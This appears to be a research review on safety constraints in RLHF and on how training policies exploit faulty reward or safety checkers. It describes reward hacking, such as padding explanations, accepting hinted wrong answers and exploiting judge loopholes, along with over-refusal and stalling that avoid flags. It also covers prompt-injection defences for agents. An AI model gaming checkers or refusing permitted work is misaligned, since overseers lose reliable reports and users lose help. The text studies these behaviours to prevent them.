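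Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, describe a cost model trained on pairwise comparisons and safety labels. It learns from the comparisons to give the more harmful response a higher cost, and from the labels to give unsafe responses a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. The policy is then trained under a limit on expected cost, with the usual alternating updates to the policy and the multiplier λ (*primal-dual* training).

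Suppose a policy gives nine responses with a cost of −1 and one with a cost of +9. The mean cost is zero, so the policy meets a mean limit of zero and the dual update leaves λ unchanged. One response is still very harmful, even though the cost model scored all ten correctly.

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call this problem *safety compensation*. In one experiment they started from a model whose average cost was already below the limit, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training under the average limit did not make it safer. The policy that Liu and colleagues considered best under a limit of zero had a mean cost of −0.58 ± 16.70. If the second number is a standard deviation and the costs roughly follow a bell curve, about 49% of the responses were over the limit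 even though the mean was below it.

Peng and colleagues address this by replacing each cost C with max(C, 0), so that safe responses count as zero and can't offset unsafe ones. In the example, this raises the mean cost from 0 to 0.9. The penalty weight grows at a rate proportional to that mean and never falls, so it keeps increasing, up to a cap, while any response is unsafe. The algorithm, called RePO, trains on safe responses for helpfulness alone and penalises cost only in unsafe ones.

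| Starting model | Training | Change in reward | Safe according to the cost model | Safe according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | None | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

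The GPT-4 column is better evidence than the cost model's column, because the cost model also supplied the training signal. GPT-4 judged partly different prompts, so the gap between the two columns doesn't by itself indicate gaming. For Alpaca, the Safe RLHF row is the model that Dai and colleagues released, which may differ from RePO in other training details. Peng and colleagues trained both Llama versions themselves, and RePO's lead was similar there, at 23 points compared with 21 for Alpaca.

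It matters whether the max is applied before or after averaging. In *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) also penalise only positive values, but they apply the max to the average excess over the limit. The policy with nine responses at −1 and one at +9 would therefore receive no penalty, and they acknowledge that their method enforces safety only in expectation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) adds a statistical guarantee to Safe RLHF, which makes it more certain that a model meets the limit, but the limit is still on expected cost.

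When costs are 0 or 1, as in the office example, none of the replies earns credit, and RePO's change to the costs has no effect. Such costs also don't reflect severity, so leaking one price counts the same as leaking the whole list.

### Limiting the worst rollouts

*Tail risk* is the risk from rare outcomes with very high costs. A common measure is *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), the average cost of the worst outcomes, for example the worst tenth. *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) illustrates CVaR with a policy that incurs no cost in 90 of 100 rollouts and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, within a budget of 25, but its CVaR for the worst tenth is 100, four times the budget.

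CVaR is useful only if costs come in degrees. With yes-or-no costs, the average over the worst tenth of rollouts is ten times the share of flagged rollouts, capped at 1, so requiring a CVaR below 0.10 would be the same as lowering the ordinary budget to 0.01.

Tetteh and Fleming measured the tail of the cost distribution in the robot simulations of Ji and colleagues. On one navigation task, a policy with a mean cost of 20 had a CVaR of 204. They then tried four families of stricter constraints, including multipliers that respond to the worst recent rollouts, on a navigation task with many hazards. As the penalty grew, task reward fell towards zero because the robots nearly stopped doing the task, but CVaR stayed above about 130, so their worst rollouts were still unsafe.

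Results were much better for simulated running robots with a speed limit, where several methods kept their CVaR within the budget and still earned high rewards. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that a policy can control the tail of its cost distribution only if it can reliably produce rollouts that are both safe and productive. One of their policies was safe in all its test runs on a running task but in only 7% on a navigation task. The explanation is tentative because every success was on a running task and every failure on a navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could account for the results.

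Another option is to constrain the whole distribution of costs. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) sort the costs of the trained policy and of the starting model and compare them rank by rank. A designer can weight the ranks. Equal weights correspond to the mean, and putting all the weight on the worst tenth corresponds to CVaR. Chittepu and colleagues report that their method produces less harmful responses than Safe RLHF and is competitive in helpfulness.

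However, their constraint adds up the improvements at ranks where the new policy is better and ignores the ranks where it is worse. Suppose every response from the starting model has a cost of 1, while nine in ten responses from the new policy have a cost of −1 and the other has a cost of 9. The measured improvement is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, although the worst response has gone from 1 to 9. Chittepu and colleagues note that their measure doesn't guarantee that one distribution is better at every rank. Putting all the weight on the worst tenth would reduce the improvement here to zero.

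*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits tail risk in multi-step agents while they run, without training them. Each task starts with a cost budget of 20. Before each step, the system samples 200 possible outputs of the proposed action, scores each one and averages the worst 5%, with slightly more weight on the highest costs. If the result exceeds the remaining budget, the system rejects the action and the agent tries another. After about three rejections, the task ends with a fixed safe reply. Each completed step uses up some of the budget, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones.

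Pan and colleagues tested this on a benchmark where attackers put malicious instructions in the agent's input. Averaged over four models, the attacks' success rate fell from 76.9% to 45.2%, and task completion without an attack rose from 61.8% to 63.6%. With GPT-5.2 on a second benchmark, usefulness fell from 76.9% to 76.4%. The main measured drawback was that computation rose to 2.34 times the original.

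They also report that the system wrongly flagged 36.68% of harmless cases with GPT-4o. But that number is exactly 100% minus the agent's usefulness score of 63.32%. The same calculation gives 43.26% for the agent with no defence, so the reported rate evidently includes every failed task, whether or not the system blocked anything. The number of harmless tasks the system blocked is therefore unknown.

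To test the tail measure, Pan and colleagues replaced it with a plain average. The success rate of attacks on GPT-4o rose from 40% to 72%, and completion without an attack fell from 80% to 72%. Another of their tests makes this less convincing as evidence for limiting the tail. Within the worst 5%, the largest weight is only about 5% higher than the smallest, so removing the weights should have made little difference, yet it raised the attacks' success rate to 68%. The cost score relies partly on words such as "send" and "delete" in tool names, and since no policy was trained against this measure, the results don't show whether one would learn to game it.

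### How refusing pays

The office agent can always tell the supplier that it is unable to help. This earns no task reward, but it also incurs no measured cost. Suppose a useful reply earns R and the checker flags it with probability f. The reply is then worth R − λf on average, and refusing is worth 0, so refusing is better when:

λ > R / f

With R = 1 and f = 0.2, the policy does better by refusing once λ is above 5. If the checker is accurate, f is the probability that the agent really leaks something, so refusing reduces true harm but gives up a useful reply.

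If the flags are false alarms, the same calculation produces *over-refusal*, in which the agent declines legitimate requests or tasks that it could do safely. Suppose 30% of requests need an answer containing a word that the checker always flags, none of these answers is harmful, and the budget is 0.10. Answering every request gives a measured cost of 0.30, so λ rises. Once λ reaches 1, which equals the reward for an answer, the policy can meet the budget by refusing 20% of all requests. This games the checker, because measured cost falls from 0.30 to 0.10 while true harm stays at zero and users get less help.

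That assumes the policy can tell which answers the checker will flag. If it can't, it has to refuse two-thirds of requests indiscriminately to bring the flagged share down to 0.10. Refusals can do further damage when costs can be negative, because a refusal that scores well below zero lowers the average and can offset a harmful answer to somebody else.

Pandit and colleagues argue that the cost model in Safe RLHF makes this kind of error because it reacts to trigger words. A cost above zero marks a response as unsafe. When a user asked about a lock-picking scene in a novel, a response that recommended calling a locksmith got a cost of 0.80. A refusal to help someone obtain government data got 0.70, apparently because it called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". A policy trained on such scores would learn to refuse in bland terms, without naming the danger.

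They attribute part of the fault to the comparisons. When annotators compare two safe responses, they have to rank one as more harmful, and training pushes its cost up, possibly above zero. Five responses to a prompt allow ten comparisons but have only five safety labels, and the imbalance grows with the number of responses. This kind of training risks the fault but doesn't make it inevitable, because the comparisons and labels can be consistent. For example, costs of −5, −4, −3, −2 and −1 rank five safe responses and keep them all below zero.

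To measure the errors, Pandit and colleagues generated responses to 1,000 prompts with a Safe RLHF model. Experts confirmed at least 714 of the responses as safe, but Safe RLHF's cost model marked only 94 as safe, and 8 of those were unsafe. It therefore wrongly marked at least 628 safe responses as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues then trained a replacement on 2,500 responses labeled simply as safe or unsafe. It marked 786 of the 1,000 responses as safe, 72 of them wrongly.

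Peng and colleagues found that Safe RLHF's cost model rated 90.6% of a Safe RLHF model's responses as safe, but Pandit and colleagues' figure is 9.4%. The teams used different prompts, but the two figures add up to 100%, so one team may have misread the sign of the cost. Until someone checks this, the size of the keyword problem is uncertain, although the individual examples show how it would work.

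The replacement could also encourage over-refusal, for a different reason. Pandit and colleagues labelled a response unsafe if it contained information that could assist wrongdoing, whatever the user's purpose, so a chemistry teacher would get the same refusal as a poisoner.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Safe RLHF made models too cautious. Liu and colleagues measured an average cost of −11.64 for the released model, far below the limit of zero, and an average reward of only 0.39, compared with 1.78 for a model with ordinary fine-tuning and no safety training. However, the two started from different base models, and nobody counted refusals in this comparison.

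### When quitting is the safe choice

An agent should stop some tasks before completing them. Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025), in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a certain note. The note contains two addresses and the transfer is irreversible, so the sensible thing is to stop and ask the user which address they meant.

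They tested 12 language models on 144 such tasks, where the request is innocent but leaves out something important. Another model simulated the tools, and a model judge scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. They did not train the agents. One version of the prompt only told the agents they could quit, and a second told them they must quit if, for example, they could not rule out harm from any available action.

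The permission to quit raised average safety by 0.17 and lowered average helpfulness by less than 0.01. The explicit instruction raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. These averages include several models that almost never quit. Among the six proprietary models, the explicit instruction raised safety by 0.64 and lowered helpfulness by about 0.10.

| Model, with explicit instruction | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
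|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The scoring favours quitting because an agent that makes no risky tool call gets the full 3 points for safety, even if it quits immediately. If every task that Claude 4 Sonnet quit earned 3 points, the tasks it continued averaged only 0.2. The gain would then come entirely from quitting rather than from working more carefully. Quitting also could not reduce helpfulness much, since a score of 1 means only a small chance that the agent did what the user wanted. Because every task was risky by design, the study could not detect whether agents also quit ordinary work.

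Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, trained agents to decide whether to act or refuse and tested them on both harmful and harmless tasks. In their method, MOSAIC, the agent plans, optionally writes out a safety check, and then either uses a tool or calls a special refusal tool that ends the task. The agent produces four rollouts for each training task. A model judge compares every pair and picks the safer, more appropriate one, and the number of comparisons a rollout wins is the main part of its reward in GRPO. MOSAIC uses no budget or multiplier. A refusal earns a high reward only if the judge prefers it to the agent's other attempts at the same task.

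One of the tests, AgentHarm, pairs each harmful task with a harmless one that differs only in intent. The last column is the refusal rate on harmful tasks minus the refusal rate on harmless ones, so a higher number means that the agent distinguishes the two better.

| Model | Refuses harmful tasks | Refuses harmless tasks | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 61 → 72 points |
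| Phi-4 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 51 → 69 points |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 73 → 66 points |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 64 → 59 points |

Training made two models better at telling harmful tasks from harmless ones. It made the other two worse, mainly because they learned to refuse harmless tasks more often. Phi-4 was overcautious at first, and training made it much more useful but a little less safe. Most of these results come from a single training run. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the Qwen2.5 run six times, the refusal rate for harmful tasks ranged from 75% to 94%, so a change of a few points is weak evidence that training had an effect.

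### Telling prudence from gaming

A refusal is prudent if going ahead would probably have caused harm and the agent had no safe way to do the task, and it is gaming if a safe answer was available and refusing only avoided a flag. The most direct test is to run the tasks that the trained policy refuses in a simulation with refusal disabled. If most of them lead to harm, the refusals were justified. Bonagiri and colleagues ran all their tasks with and without the option to quit, but they report only averages over the whole set, not results for the tasks that each agent quit.

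Pairs of harmful and harmless tasks are another good test, because a prudent agent refuses more of the harmful tasks without refusing more of the harmless ones. The pairs should also vary the wording. If the agent refuses a harmless request that mentions "lock-picking" but accepts a harmful one that avoids the word, it has learned which words the checker flags.

Another useful measure is the rate of harm among tasks where the agent was helpful, which Agarwal and colleagues reported for a test of privacy leaks. For Qwen2.5, training reduced leaks from 32% to 26% of all responses and from 48% to 37% of the helpful ones, so the model did handle private data better. Most of Phi-4's apparent gain in safety came from helping less. Its leaks fell from 38% to 32% overall but only from 42% to 41% among helpful responses, and its average helpfulness fell from 2.61 to 2.27 out of 3.

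The average harm score on the tasks an agent does not refuse can mislead if the agent refuses most tasks. Giving GPT-4o the MOSAIC instructions and refusal tool, without any training, raised its refusal rate on harmful tasks from 0% to 92%. Its average harm score on the tasks it did not refuse rose from 0.31 to 0.67, probably because these were the tasks whose harm it failed to recognise. It had not become more dangerous, since its average harm score over all the tasks fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

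An agent can also stall by rereading files or asking needless questions until it runs out of steps. It never calls the refusal tool, so stalling doesn't add to a count of refusals and wouldn't use up a separate refusal budget. Unfinished tasks therefore belong in the same count as refusals, except those where the agent stopped to ask a question it needed answered.

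## Which checker errors a policy learns to exploit

How much a checker's errors harm training depends on whether the policy can gain from them by changing its behaviour. A checker that is wrong about one rollout in five can still train a good policy, while another that is wrong less often can ruin it. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty checkers and concluded that the structure of an error matters more than its rate. Most of those studies concern mathematics or programming, where a checker accepts or rejects an answer. For a safety checker, accepting a wrong answer corresponds to missing a violation, and rejecting a correct one to a false alarm.

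Checkers also differ in whether they tend to reject correct answers or accept wrong ones. On a standard set of mathematics problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. A language model checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers to the same problems and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Unit tests mostly err by accepting incorrect programs, because they omit some inputs.

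### Selection error and signed gap

In the access-rights experiments of Arunkumar and colleagues, an access-control system allows or blocks an agent's action, and the policy has to explain the decision. The system applies an ordered list of rules to ten features of the request, such as the tool, the user's role and whether the message contains personal data. The features can combine in only 124,416 ways, so a program can examine them all and list every *minimal sufficient reason* for any decision. Such a reason is a set of features whose values determine the decision whatever the other features are, and would no longer do so if any feature were removed from the set.

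Suppose the system blocks an email because the sender is an intern, the message contains personal data and the recipient is outside the company, and no other set of features would explain the decision. An explanation has high *precision* if most of the features it cites belong to that reason, and high *recall* if it covers most of the reason. The true score combines the two:

F₁ = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

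Explanations also lose points for being too long or for naming the wrong decision. A faulty checker might measure only recall. The table compares the two scores for three explanations.

| Explanation | Precision | Recall | True score | Recall-only checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: cites the three relevant features | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| B: cites all ten features | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.46 | 1.00 |
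| C: cites two of the three relevant features | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

*Selection error* is the probability that a checker prefers the worse of two rollouts, with a tie counted as half an error. The recall-only checker ties A with B, correctly ranks A above C, and incorrectly ranks B above C. Its selection error on these explanations is (0.5 + 0 + 1) / 3 = 0.5, the same as choosing at random.

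The *signed gap* is the checker's average score minus the average true score. Here it is about +0.14, so the checker is *optimistic*, meaning it scores behaviour as better than it is. A *pessimistic* checker has a negative gap.

A checker can have a large gap and no selection error. If it subtracts 0.3 from every true score, its gap is −0.3 but it still ranks every pair correctly. GRPO compares each rollout with the average of its group, so the missing 0.3 cancels out. (The multiplier is a different matter, because the dual update compares measured cost with a fixed budget.)

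### Four results of training on a faulty checker

Arunkumar and colleagues degraded the exact checker in seven ways and trained the four-billion-parameter model Qwen3-4B on each version for 150 steps. Every run started from the same model, which had a true score of 0.731 on access rules kept out of training. They measured the selection errors and gaps in the table on prepared explanations, without a trained policy. Where the table lists two results, they come from two runs.

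| Checker used as the reward | Selection error | Signed gap | Steps without signal | Final true score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0 | 11, 24 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Sufficiency (do the cited features fix the decision?) | 0.209 | +0.185 | 68, 51 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Recall only | 0.193 | +0.052 | 75 | 0.692 |
| Decision only | 0.453 | +0.163 | 137 | 0.714 |
| 5% noise | 0.080 | −0.027 | 0 | 0.821 |
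| 15% noise | 0.192 | −0.060 | 0 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| 30% noise | 0.351 | −0.117 | 0 | 0.641 |
| One access rule missing | 0.066 | −0.083 | 16, 4 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Similar features merged | 0.036 | +0.020 | 9, 12 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| Language model lists the cited features | 0.090 | −0.067 | 26 | 0.865 |

The policy learned to pad its explanations with extra features. The sufficiency checker tests whether the cited features are enough to determine the decision, so citing more of them never lowers the score. In the first run, the checker's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The average number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in the second. One explanation from late in training cited eight features, only three of them relevant. The checker gave it 1.00, but its true score was 0.55. The padded explanations were not unusually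 long, so a word-count monitor would not have detected the change. Training on recall alone also led to padding.

**Saturation.** The decision-only checker tests whether the explanation names the right decision, which almost every explanation did from the start. In 137 of the 150 steps, all eight rollouts in the group received the same score, so the policy learned nothing from those steps. The final true score of 0.714 was close to the starting score.

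The noisy checkers randomly change whether each feature counts as cited. With ten features and a 15% chance of changing each one, about 80% of rollouts contain at least one error (1 − 0.85¹⁰). At 5% noise the policy still improved almost as much as with the exact checker, but at 15% and 30% it ended worse than it began. Under an earlier training recipe with larger, unlimited updates and fewer rollouts per step, the policy collapsed at 15% noise, with a true score of 0.083. The damage from noise therefore depends partly on how stable the training is.

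By the end of training, the checker with a missing access rule scored explanations more than 0.3 too low, but this did not harm the policies. They finished at 0.875 and 0.840, within the range of the exact runs, because the checker still ranked most explanations correctly. Merging similar features did little harm in one run and slightly more harm than predicted in the other. The language model was also harmless, but it only listed the features that an explanation cited, and the exact formula did the rest. Listing features is much easier than deciding whether an agent's actions caused harm.

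### How much worse optimistic errors are

Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage in one formula:

damage ≈ β × s × u

Damage is how far the final true score falls below 0.871, the average for the exact checker. The other terms are the selection error s and the share u of training steps that gave any signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic checkers and 0.77 for pessimistic ones, which makes an optimistic error about 2.3 times as damaging as a pessimistic one.

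That ratio depends heavily on u. The sufficiency checker and the 15% noise checker have almost the same selection error and did almost the same damage, with values of 0.204 and 0.232 for sufficiency and 0.193 and 0.223 for noise. But the noise checker gave a signal in every step, and the sufficiency checker in only about 60% of them. Refitting the formula to the same runs without u gives a slope of 0.60 for optimistic checkers and 0.76 for pessimistic ones, so the asymmetry disappears. In this first set of runs, optimistic errors did more damage per useful step but not clearly more in total.

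The replication is better evidence for the asymmetry. Arunkumar and colleagues rewrote the training program and tested eight further configurations, some with another model, Phi-3.5-mini. Training on the sufficiency checker gave a lower true score than training on the exact one in all ten runs, and the difference exceeded two standard errors in seven. In these runs, the sufficiency checker typically lowered the true score by about 0.08 and the recall-only checker by 0.12, while 15% noise lowered it by only 0.02. Optimistic errors were therefore worse even without the adjustment for u. The estimated ratio was 3.2, but its size is very uncertain because the 95% interval runs from 1.0 to 10.5.

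The size of the damage did not replicate. Damage from the sufficiency checker averaged 0.218 in the original runs, but was between 0.017 and 0.096 in the ten new ones. Arunkumar and colleagues tested several explanations, including number of trainable parameters, numerical precision and amount of training, and none accounted for the difference. They also found more damage in a better-prepared version of Phi-3.5-mini, 0.087 instead of 0.017. A policy may need some competence before it can exploit a checker, which would make small models a poor guide to how capable ones behave.

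These experiments score explanations by small models, and nobody is harmed if an explanation cites an irrelevant feature. They are evidence about how training responds to different errors, and the sizes should not be carried over to leaks or other harms. The true score is not a perfect standard either. On real access policies that the models had not seen, the model trained to pad had the highest average F₁ of the six that Arunkumar and colleagues compared, because citing nearly everything raised recall more than it lowered precision. (The differences in F₁ were within the margin of error.)

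### Random errors and repeatable errors

Two papers report results that seem to conflict on how much checker error matters. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems. With some probability p, they switched every test result in a group of rollouts from pass to fail or from fail to pass. They then scored the trained models with the correct tests. For p up to 20%, the average score stayed within one percentage point of the 0.890 reached without noise. The loss was about two points at 30% and much larger from 40%. Each setting had only three to six runs, so the data are still consistent with a loss of up to 2.9 points at 20% noise.

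The arithmetic of group comparison explains much of this tolerance. If every result in a group is reversed, every advantage changes sign. The expected advantage is then:

(1 − p) × A + p × (−A) = (1 − 2p) × A

At p = 0.2, 60% of the signal remains and its direction is still correct. The harm from random errors does not depend on their rate alone. Reversing the results of individual rollouts is more harmful than reversing whole groups, because it scrambles the order within a group. At a rate of 10%, reversing individual results lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, while reversing whole groups lowered it to 0.891.

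In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) separate random checker errors from *systematic* ones, which depend on something in the prompt or the answer. They trained two small models on arithmetic problems and added one kind of error at a time to an exact checker.

Systematically rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every correct answer written in English, and the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then kept improving at arithmetic. At best, a policy can similarly avoid a safety checker's false alarms without giving up the task, but if it has no way to do so, false alarms can lead to over-refusal.

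Systematically accepting wrong answers did more lasting damage. When the checker accepted any answer close enough to the right one, nearly every answer passed after about 50 steps, and learning stalled below the level reached with the exact checker. Gupta and Joshi report that accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly". When the accepted word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with the exact checker.

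The two words had such different effects because of the behaviour that came with them. A model could begin with "Certainly" and then do the arithmetic properly. Rewarding "python" encouraged it to write something that looked like a program, followed by an invented result. Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern t:

C(t) = the average true advantage of the answers that contain t

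If C(t) is positive, answers with the pattern tend to be better than average, so rewarding the pattern usually leads to a plateau. If C(t) is negative and the pattern is common at the start, rewarding it can make accuracy collapse. Patterns that were rare and bad tended to disappear before they could do damage.

A comparison by Egashira and colleagues is direct evidence against judging a checker by its error rate. They took the checker that accepted near misses on both sides of the right answer and narrowed it to accept them on only one side. The narrowed checker accepted strictly fewer wrong answers, but the models trained with it ended up less accurate, especially the larger one. This is probably because one-sided errors pushed the model towards consistently guessing too high or too low.

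Plesner and colleagues tested a different kind of error, so the papers contradict each other less than their titles suggest. They drew fresh random errors each time a problem came up, and they state that this does not model a checker's persistent blind spots. They also tried replacing the tests with language model judges that predicted whether each program would pass. Training with a judge of 30 billion parameters reached a score of 0.871. With a judge of four billion, the score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652 while the judge's own ratings rose. They did only one run with each judge, but the run with the smaller judge looks very much like the result that Egashira and colleagues describe.

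Keyword searches, classifiers and model judges all make repeatable errors, so studies of such errors are a better guide to safety checkers than studies of random noise. A finding that training tolerates 20% random noise does not apply to a text search that always misses reworded prices.

However, the effects of both kinds of error vary. Random errors leave a fraction 1 − m − f of the signal, where m is the rate of missed violations and f is the rate of false alarms. In theory, any positive fraction should only slow learning. But Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Lv and colleagues in which one model's performance barely dropped when 40% of the rewards were reversed, while Llama 3.1 8B collapsed at 30%.

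Repeatable errors can also be harmless. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) studied the mistakes that occur naturally in incomplete sets of program tests. Gupta and Joshi report that these mistakes inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on held-out problems by only 0.20, so training on the misleading score did not make the model noticeably worse.

### When the score rises and correct behaviour falls

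In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) work out when training on a fixed, faulty checker makes the policy worse. They assume the checker accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If p is the share of answers the checker accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, then p(1 − q) is the share of all answers that are both accepted and correct.

Suppose training raises acceptance from 50% to 60%, while the wrong share of accepted answers doubles from 20% to 40%. Correct answers fall from 0.5 × 0.8 = 40% to 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%, although the reward has gone up. In continuous time, correctness falls whenever:

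p × (rate of change of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of change of p)

The left side is the correctness lost because a larger share of accepted answers is wrong, and the right side is the correctness gained from accepting more answers.

Two effects drive the growth of q. First, wrong answers contribute to the training signal in proportion to their share of accepted answers, so a larger share strengthens the push toward wrong answers. Second, because the policy uses the same parameters for all answers, a change that makes correct answers more likely than rejected ones may make accepted errors even more likely than correct answers. This second effect can also limit the errors instead.

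In a simple simulation, the effect of training on correctness depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness improved along with the reward. At 30% it improved and then declined, and at 50% it declined throughout. Stopping an evaluation early could therefore mislead, since the first results in the 30% case would have looked like success.

Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to given rules. The checker checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which only those two digits were correct. After GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

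They also prove that records from such training cannot show whether the checker is accepting wrong answers. If the same checker accepts only correct answers in one world and some wrong ones in another, the policy gets the same rewards and learns the same behaviour in both, so the records are identical. The same reasoning applies to a safety limit, so keeping better logs of measured cost and the multiplier λ does not help.

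Additional labels do help. Moya and colleagues audited some of the accepted answers and corrected each update to make the errors they found less likely. They removed any part of the correction that would have lowered the acceptance rate, so that correct answers, rather than rejected ones, would replace the errors. 97.2% of answers were correct when they audited every accepted answer, and 95.2% when they audited a quarter.

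This result is encouraging, but the conditions were very favourable. The audits were always right, and there was only one type of error. The proof behind the method requires audits to cover all the errors the policy produces, but partial coverage worked in the experiment because the audited errors resembled the rest. Audits that covered only pasted price lists would help less if the policy had begun to reword the lists.

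### When a policy finds a loophole

Before GRPO, Moya and colleagues fine-tuned their model on demonstrations that included copied hints, so it had already learned to exploit the checker. A policy without that fine-tuning must first sample the exploit by chance, because training can reinforce only behavior that the policy samples and the checker rewards.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, combine these two conditions in a measure called *exposure*:

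exposure = rollouts per step × how often the policy produces a pattern × how often the checker accepts it

In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on mathematics problems, and a language model judged 256 answers per step. Some judges accept answers with no mathematical content, such as a single bracket or a bare statement that the answer is correct. Suppose a judge accepts the bracket 90% of the time, but the policy produces it in only 0.3% of answers. The exposure is 256 × 0.003 × 0.9, or about 0.7 rewarded answers per step. If the policy produces the bare statement in 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, the exposure is about 6.1. The policy will probably exploit the bare statement first, even though the judge accepts the bracket at a higher rate.

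Experiments by Lyu and colleagues support this. They measured the exposure of 14 patterns before training and then completed 36 main runs with seven judges. The policy began to exploit a pattern in 12 of the runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. Exploitation also started earlier when exposure was higher, usually after the policy had been rewarded for the pattern a few hundred times. Lyu and colleagues then set up six runs in which exposure predicted that one pattern would be exploited first, while either the acceptance rate or the policy's own habits predicted another. In all six, the policy first exploited the pattern that exposure predicted.

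A judge's overall accuracy was a poor guide to whether policies would exploit it. On the policy's ordinary answers, one judge was 97.9% accurate and another 93.3%. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in one of three. The more accurate judge was much more likely to accept empty answers.

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the model had at first solved once or twice in eight attempts. In a group of eight answers of which the judge accepts a share q, an accepted answer has an advantage of:

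√(7(1 − q) / 8q)

On hard problems the judges accepted about 20% of answers, which gave each accepted answer an advantage of roughly 1.9. On easy problems they accepted about 64%, and the advantage was 0.7. An accepted empty answer therefore received over two and a half times as much advantage on a hard problem, where it was often the only answer to be rewarded. For an agent with a safety limit, the equivalent of a hard problem may be a task that is difficult to complete safely. An undetected violation could then be the best-scoring rollout in its group, whereas an easier task would also produce several safe and successful rollouts.

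Exposure does not fully predict what happens later. In several runs, a second pattern replaced the first because the judge accepted it more often. Fixing one flaw may also lead the policy to exploit another. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern a policy had exploited, exploitation of another began 10 to 20 steps later than in the original run.

These results required planting the patterns in the fine-tuning data. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 patterns, and no policy exploited one within 300 steps unless its fine-tuning data had included them. The study is good evidence about which known flaw a policy exploits first, but it does not show how soon a policy would discover an unlisted one. Finding unlisted flaws requires searching the checker itself before training.

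Error rates measured before training can also become outdated. Gupta and Joshi describe a checker that rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% of those from a stronger one. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) used monitors to penalize the policy. Monitors with random errors performed as well as or better than monitors that were equally or more accurate but whose errors shifted with the policy.

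### Capping a score where it stops tracking quality

An older approach accepts that a score will fail if it is optimized hard enough, and tries to stop before that point. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. Its replies received two automatic scores. One measured how closely a reply matched the wording of a reference reply, and the other measured whether it had the same purpose, such as asking a question. As a stand-in for human ratings, they used an average of several other text-quality measures.

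Training on either score alone raised quality at first and then lowered it. Quality peaks at a value called the *proxy point*. The best pair of values for the two scores together differed from the two separate peaks because the scores were correlated. A designer with several checkers therefore can't find the right limit for each one separately.

The most successful method tested keeps the policy as close as possible to the original model while requiring each score to equal its proxy point. Each score has its own multiplier, which can be positive or negative, so training can raise a score that is too low or lower one that is too high. This method gave better quality than a fixed weighting of the two scores, and the advantage lasted when training ran three times as long. Setting the targets 10% lower or higher gave worse results.

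An ordinary safety budget gives only part of this protection. The pressure to reduce measured cost weakens below the budget, but nothing pushes the cost back up. With a budget of zero, the pressure continues until the checker reports no violations. If the checker raises false alarms or misses some harm, the policy may achieve the last reductions by adapting to those errors instead of behaving more safely. A somewhat higher budget could then lead to less true harm, although Moskovitz and colleagues did not test safety limits.

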